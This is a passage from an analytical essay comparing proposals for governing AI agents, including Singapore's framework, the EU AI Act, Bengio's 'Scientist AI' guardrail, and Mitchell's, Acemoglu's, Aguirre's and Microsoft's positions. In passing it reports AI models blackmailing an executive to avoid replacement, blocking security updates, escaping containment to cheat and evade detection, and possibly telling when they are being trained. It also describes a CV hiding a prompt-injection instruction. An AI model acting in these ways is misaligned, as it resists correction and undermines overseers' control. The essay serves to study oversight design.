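Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a framework for agents on 22 January 2026, more than three months before the six agencies' guidance. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) calls it the first of its kind in the world and lists its four parts: assessing and limiting risks in advance, making people meaningfully accountable, adding technical controls, and helping users act responsibly.

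According to Computer Weekly, the framework covers both unauthorised actions and automation bias, so it addresses both agents' permissions and human review. The framework is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

### One agent that rejects job applicants

Suppose a company receives 1,000 applications for a job. Its agent reads them, scores the applicants, invites 100 to interviews and sends rejections to the other 900.

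The six agencies would probably advise against using an agent for this, because the applications contain personal data and a mistake can keep someone from getting a job. If the company went ahead, it could apply their controls by limiting the agent to reading the folder of applications and drafting emails, not sending them. It could start with applications from past vacancies, record the reason for each score, and have a recruiter approve the rejections. It would also need to protect the agent from prompt injection, since an applicant could hide an instruction in a CV to give it the top score.

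The agent is high-risk under the AI Act, and would remain so even if a recruiter approved its decisions. From December 2027, Article 14 will require the agent to be designed so that someone can override its decisions and stop it, but will not require a person to approve each rejection. The EU's data protection law separately restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people.

In Singapore, the company could use the agent after assessing and limiting the risks. It would name the people accountable for the agent's decisions, add technical controls and make sure recruiters understood their responsibilities.

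| | Six agencies | EU AI Act | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that rejects applicants | Probably too sensitive for now | High-risk | Acceptable if the company manages the risks |
| Same software, but it only ranks them | Outside the definition of agentic AI | Still high-risk | Probably outside the framework |
| Main protection | Limits on access, and approval of costly actions | Ability to understand, override and stop the system | Limits set in advance, and accountable people |
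| Legal force | None | Binding, from 2 December 2027 for hiring | None, but other laws still apply |

Under any of these rules, a recruiter could easily check the wrong group of applicants. The agent's most harmful mistakes are among the 900 people it rejected, but recruiters naturally look at the 100 who are coming to interviews. Suppose 5% of the rejections, or 45, are wrong. Rereading all 900 applications at three minutes each would take 45 hours, and a recruiter who caught 34% of the mistakes, as the doctors who used CORA did, would find about 15 of the wrongly rejected applicants.

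Rereading a random sample of 50 would take only two and a half hours. The sample would have a 93% chance of including at least one wrongly rejected applicant, but with the same catch rate, the recruiter would have only about a 58% chance of recognising one. The company could also hold the rejection emails for a week, as Railway now delays deletions. If the recruiter found a mistake, the company could correct the agent and rerun all 900 applications before turning anyone away.

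## Scientist AI and other proposals to limit AI to advice

The six agencies, the EU and Singapore all assume that companies will build agents, and try to make those agents safer. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) instead proposed building a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts events but has no goals of its own. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, founded the Montreal nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to develop it.

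The proposal resembles the tool AI that Karnofsky described in 2012, but Karnofsky's tool would search for the action that best achieved a goal and then report it. A Scientist AI would only estimate how likely a statement is to be true, including statements about what an action would cause.

### A model of the world and a machine that answers questions

The first part, the world model, generates theories about what caused the observations in its data. It gives more weight to theories that are simpler or fit the data better. Each extra bit of information needed to write a theory down halves its initial weight, so a theory ten bits longer than its rival starts with about a thousandth of the rival's weight.

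The second part, the inference machine, estimates how likely an answer *Y* is, given a question and its context *X*. It does not pick the best theory. Ideally, it averages the predictions of all of them:

P(*Y* | *X*) = sum over theories of P(theory | data) × P(*Y* | *X*, theory)

No computer could list every theory, so a neural network would approximate the average. If it does this well, its answers are calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the statements it rates as 90% likely are true.

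The designers also want the system to distinguish "someone wrote *X*" from "*X* is true". On the heparin ward, it would treat the record of 176 kilograms as evidence that someone entered that number, without assuming that the patient weighed that much.

Bengio and colleagues propose using the system as a guardrail for agents:

1. An agent proposes an action, such as setting the pump to 3,168 units per hour.
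2. The Scientist AI considers the plausible interpretations of a safety rule, such as "do not endanger the patient".
3. It estimates the probability that the action would break the rule under at least one of them.
4. If the probability is above a threshold chosen by people, the software blocks the action.

Suppose the world model assigns 90% probability to the theory that the patient weighs 176 kilograms and 10% to the theory that someone confused pounds with kilograms. The proposed rate would cause a serious bleed in 1% of patients under the first theory and 30% under the second. The weighted average risk is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.9%, so a guardrail with a 2% threshold would block the action. Software that used only the more likely theory would estimate the risk at 1% and allow the action.

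This works only if the world model includes a mix-up between units as a possible explanation. Bengio and colleagues concede that no feasible amount of training can guarantee that the system finds every good theory, and suggest starting it with all existing human theories.

### What LawZero has built and tested

According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026), LawZero began with $40 million from philanthropists and plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, with the guardrail as the first use. The 2025 plan was to adapt an existing language model as a guardrail in the short term and train a Scientist AI from scratch later. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the system's core components.

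Most of what LawZero has published is theory. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous system. It lists requirements for the software that would separate facts from claims in the training data, but it does not include a finished method and leaves empirical tests to future work.

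The research that LawZero listed in November 2026 includes an experiment on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers switched off some of a model's internal signals, or added random noise to them, while it processed one sentence. They then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed, and it often answered with perfect accuracy. Developers sometimes switch off signals this way during training, so a model might be able to tell when it is being trained and behave differently. The result is a reason to worry about current models, but the experiment did not test whether a Scientist AI would be safer.

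### Which dangers disappear without goals

Bengio and colleagues argue that an agent needs intelligence, a means of acting and goals to be dangerous. A Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and its only means of acting would be to report probabilities.

If the design works, it avoids several problems from earlier cases. A system with no preference about the future has no reason to blackmail an executive who plans to replace it, as models did in Anthropic's simulations, or to block security updates to protect an uptime score. It also has no reason to tell a patient a lie that makes its own prediction come true, as in Yudkowsky's example against tool AI. Bostrom pointed out that a system that only answers questions can still pursue a goal through its answers, and the LawZero design tries to prevent this during training.

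The main safeguard is "consequence invariance", which means that training never rewards the system for what its answers lead people to do. Ordinary chatbot training breaks this rule because it rewards answers that users like. A company would also break it by testing several versions on customers and keeping the one with the best results. Under the rule, the company could record those results as data for a later training run, but could not use them to choose between versions.

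Even with this rule, training might produce a dangerous system by accident. Bengio and colleagues therefore compare possible systems with similar training errors. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous systems in any such group before training, and *C* the largest factor by which training can increase a group's share. Then

chance of a dangerous system ≤ *C* × *R*

If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. The argument for a small *R* is that serious, sustained harm requires many wrong safety judgements that fit together. In one example, the system approves a mental-health chatbot's replies, and harming 100 users takes 100 wrong approvals per user, or 10,000 in total. If 1% of possible systems would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 0.01 to the power 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

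The researchers say that number is only an illustration. A single flaw, such as underestimating the harm that flattery does, could cause all 10,000 errors at once. The inequality doesn't require the errors to be independent, but nobody can calculate *R* or *C* directly. If testers found many dangerous systems in one group, they could show that *R* was too high, but finding none would not prove that it was low. The theorem is useful mainly because it states what must be true for the design to be safe.

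### Which dangers remain

A system without goals can still be wrong. The formal argument compares the system's answers with the best conclusion from the available data, which may be mistaken, and does not cover harm from honest errors. Calibration helps, but if a calibrated system gives a probability of 95% to each of 1,000 statements, about 50 will be false and the user won't know which. Doctors who used CORA caught only a third of its wrong answers, and an honest system's explanations could be just as persuasive. The LawZero design would give each statement in an explanation its own probability, which might direct readers to the weak step, as the coloured lights seem to have done for doctors using ChatGPT.

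Accurate predictions can also cause what they predict. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if its depositors stay calm and a 90% chance if they panic. A public forecast of 5% would keep them calm and a forecast of 90% would make them panic, so either forecast would be correct. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues suggested asking the system what would happen if nobody saw its answer, and having a second copy judge whether releasing the answer would do harm. The 2026 design has separate software choose between the forecasts using criteria that people have to write and can audit, such as which forecast leads to less harm.

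People could also misuse the system to design weapons or propaganda. The proposed defence is again a second copy of the system, which would block dangerous answers. This protects the public only as long as the operator keeps the second copy switched on.

The same weakness affects the defence against a user who adds an action loop by repeatedly asking the Scientist AI what an agent would do next and carrying out the answer. Tallinn described a similar loop to Karnofsky. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this danger and say that guardrails, security and law would all be needed, because technical measures alone cannot prevent it.

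LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes current research on extensions that can take actions. Ordinary, auditable code would carry out the actions, and the guardrail would block any it rated too risky. The aim is therefore to move goals out of the model and into code that people can read, which is less restrictive than limiting AI to advice.

Such an agent could still do harm through a series of steps that are each acceptable. Suppose the guardrail allows any action that raises the odds of a disaster by no more than 10%. If the effects multiply, 50 such actions could raise the odds 117-fold, increasing the risk from 0.1% to about 10%. The 2026 paper acknowledges the problem and suggests a risk budget for the whole series, but leaves the details to later work.

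The formal argument also assumes that withholding an answer is the safe choice. This might not be true on the heparin ward, because if the guardrail blocks a necessary dose reduction, the pump keeps running at the old rate. Bengio and colleagues say such cases need a separate analysis.

### Whether a system that only predicts could compete

LawZero says its approach involves no trade-off between accuracy and safety. Even if that is right, customers also pay for finished work, and working code is worth more to a software company than an accurate forecast of which code will fail.

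Limiting AI to advice might be less of a drawback in scientific research. A Scientist AI could propose the experiments most likely to show which of several theories is right, and people could carry them out. Bengio and colleagues also accept agents with narrow abilities, such as software that drives a car, if their limited intelligence keeps the risk low.

The guardrail is the part of the proposal that best addresses competition, because companies could keep their agents. Bengio and colleagues say that it must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, and in the 2026 design it compares the risk of acting with the risk of not acting. If each estimate takes as much computing as the agent's own step, checking every step triples the computing required. The added delay is still far shorter than a minute's wait for a person, so Gwern's argument about speed applies less strongly to a guardrail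 than to human review.

False alarms could be a larger problem. Suppose an agent proposes 100,000 actions, of which ten are dangerous, and the guardrail blocks 99% of the dangerous ones and 1% of the safe ones. The guardrail would stop nearly all ten dangerous actions, along with about 1,000 harmless ones. Anyone reviewing the blocked actions would find only about one in 100 to be dangerous, and might soon start approving them without checking.

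The guardrail would also have to work better than existing products. Anthropic's automated check stopped most dangerous commands in a test, without needing a new kind of AI. An honest predictor might do better when an agent disguises its actions, but LawZero has not yet shown this.

Companies and countries racing each other may not wait for that evidence. Bengio and colleagues think only global coordination can end the race, and hope that governments will agree more easily if they can get most of AI's benefits without powerful agents. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Bengio cites recent incidents in which agents escaped containment to cheat on tasks and tried to avoid detection. These incidents make his worry about agents more credible but don't show that his alternative works.

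### Mitchell: keep people in control of what agents may do

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face argue that the more control people give up to an AI system, the greater the risk to people. They hold that the risks outweigh the benefits at the highest level of autonomy, where a system can write and run new code without limits set in advance. Their argument does not depend on whether AI has goals.

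They support this with the example of a false alarm in 1980, when American warning computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People checked the warning against other systems and found that it was wrong. An autonomous system with authority to respond might not have made that check.

The position still allows agents that work within limits, such as one that adjusts a heparin pump within a range set by doctors. Its case for limiting permissions is persuasive, since such limits would have prevented the loss at PocketOS. The position is less persuasive where the remaining control is a person clicking "approve", because Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands.

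### Acemoglu: the economic case for advisers

In a March 2025 commentary published by Gulf Times, the economist and 2024 Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu prefers "AI as adviser" to "autonomous AI" even if the agents do exactly what their owners want. He argues that people learn by making decisions, and that an industry focused on autonomous agents will replace more workers and share the gains less widely.

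Acemoglu's most original point is about bargaining by AI agents. Suppose a part costs a seller $60 to make and is worth $100 to the only buyer. Any price between these benefits both, and two people might settle on $80. A buyer's agent that never offers more than $61 could force the seller to accept a profit of $1. If the seller then gets an agent that never accepts less than $99, there is no sale, and together they lose the $40 they could have shared. Acemoglu compares this to the game of "chicken", in which two drivers race towards each other and crash if neither swerves.

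An adviser might recommend the same hard line, but the owner could still give way when the deal was about to collapse. An opponent who knows this has a reason to hold out, so each company may gain from handing negotiations to an agent, even though all of them would be better off if nobody did. If Acemoglu is right, companies won't limit themselves to advisers without a common rule.

The argument applies best to bargaining between parties who have few alternatives. A seller with ten other customers can ignore a stubborn agent. Owners can also instruct their agents to compromise. The argument barely applies to decisions about heparin, where nobody gains by holding out.

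### Aguirre: stop short of autonomous general intelligence

In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, reads "AGI" as autonomous general intelligence and argues that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, broad ability and great intelligence. Developers could still build systems that lack one of the three. A self-driving car acts by itself but lacks broad ability, since it only drives. Chatbots can discuss almost anything, but they lack high autonomy because they wait for a person to prompt them.

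Aguirre proposes limits on the computing power used to train and run AI, strict legal liability for systems that combine all three properties, and safety requirements that increase with risk. A computing limit is attractive because inspectors could check it from outside, by counting chips and measuring electricity use. They wouldn't need to know whether a model had goals or whether its reviewers were paying attention.

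However, a fixed limit on computing power allows more capable systems each year as programmers find more efficient methods, so governments would have to keep lowering it and agree on it with their rivals. A general chatbot may also need only a harness and some permissions to become a general agent, and these use little extra computing power. Aguirre's limits would therefore have to cover how people use a model as well as how developers train it.

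### Microsoft: agents that would rather fail than break a rule

Microsoft accepts that its models will act, and wants to train them to put human control first. In September 2026 it published Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, described as a constitution of sorts for future models (Deccan Chronicle, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). The 37-page draft will guide model development from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). Microsoft asked for feedback on it (Woollacott, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, 2026).

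Microsoft's draft code of conduct for AI ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). It requires models to accept being shut down and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training when it was published.

An agent that followed this rule at PocketOS would have reported the login problem and stopped. The rule is a smaller sacrifice than giving up agents, because it matters only when the task and the rules conflict.

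Its weakness is that a trained priority, like a written instruction, does not block anything by itself. Training on a code may work better than adding instructions later, but a model can still break a rule without recognising it. Bengio's objection is more fundamental. He thinks the usual training methods can create goals that nobody intended, and a model with such goals might follow the code only while it expected to be watched.

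### What evidence would favour each proposal

| Proposal | What it still allows | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI | Prediction, and agents that it checks | It catches more disguised harmful actions than existing checks, with no more false alarms |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Agents within limits set by people | With the same model and tasks, serious harm rises sharply once those limits go, while the benefits hardly increase |
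| Acemoglu | AI that advises | Negotiations fail more often when agents can sign deals than when people get the same advice and decide |
| Aguirre | AI that lacks autonomy, breadth or high intelligence | Such systems deliver most of the benefits, and inspectors can detect violations |
| Microsoft | Agents that accept human control | Agents trained on the code reliably stop when a task requires breaking a rule, even when they see no sign of a test |

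Researchers could run the tests for Mitchell's and Acemoglu's positions with today's models. For Acemoglu's, they could pay people according to the deals they reach, give half of them an adviser and the other half an agent built on the same model, and compare the failed negotiations and the prices. Microsoft could test its code by training two copies of a model, one with the code and one without, and giving both tasks that nobody can finish within the rules. Once LawZero has a working system, outsiders could mix harmful actions into a list of ordinary ones and compare how its guardrail and Anthropic's automated check perform on that list.
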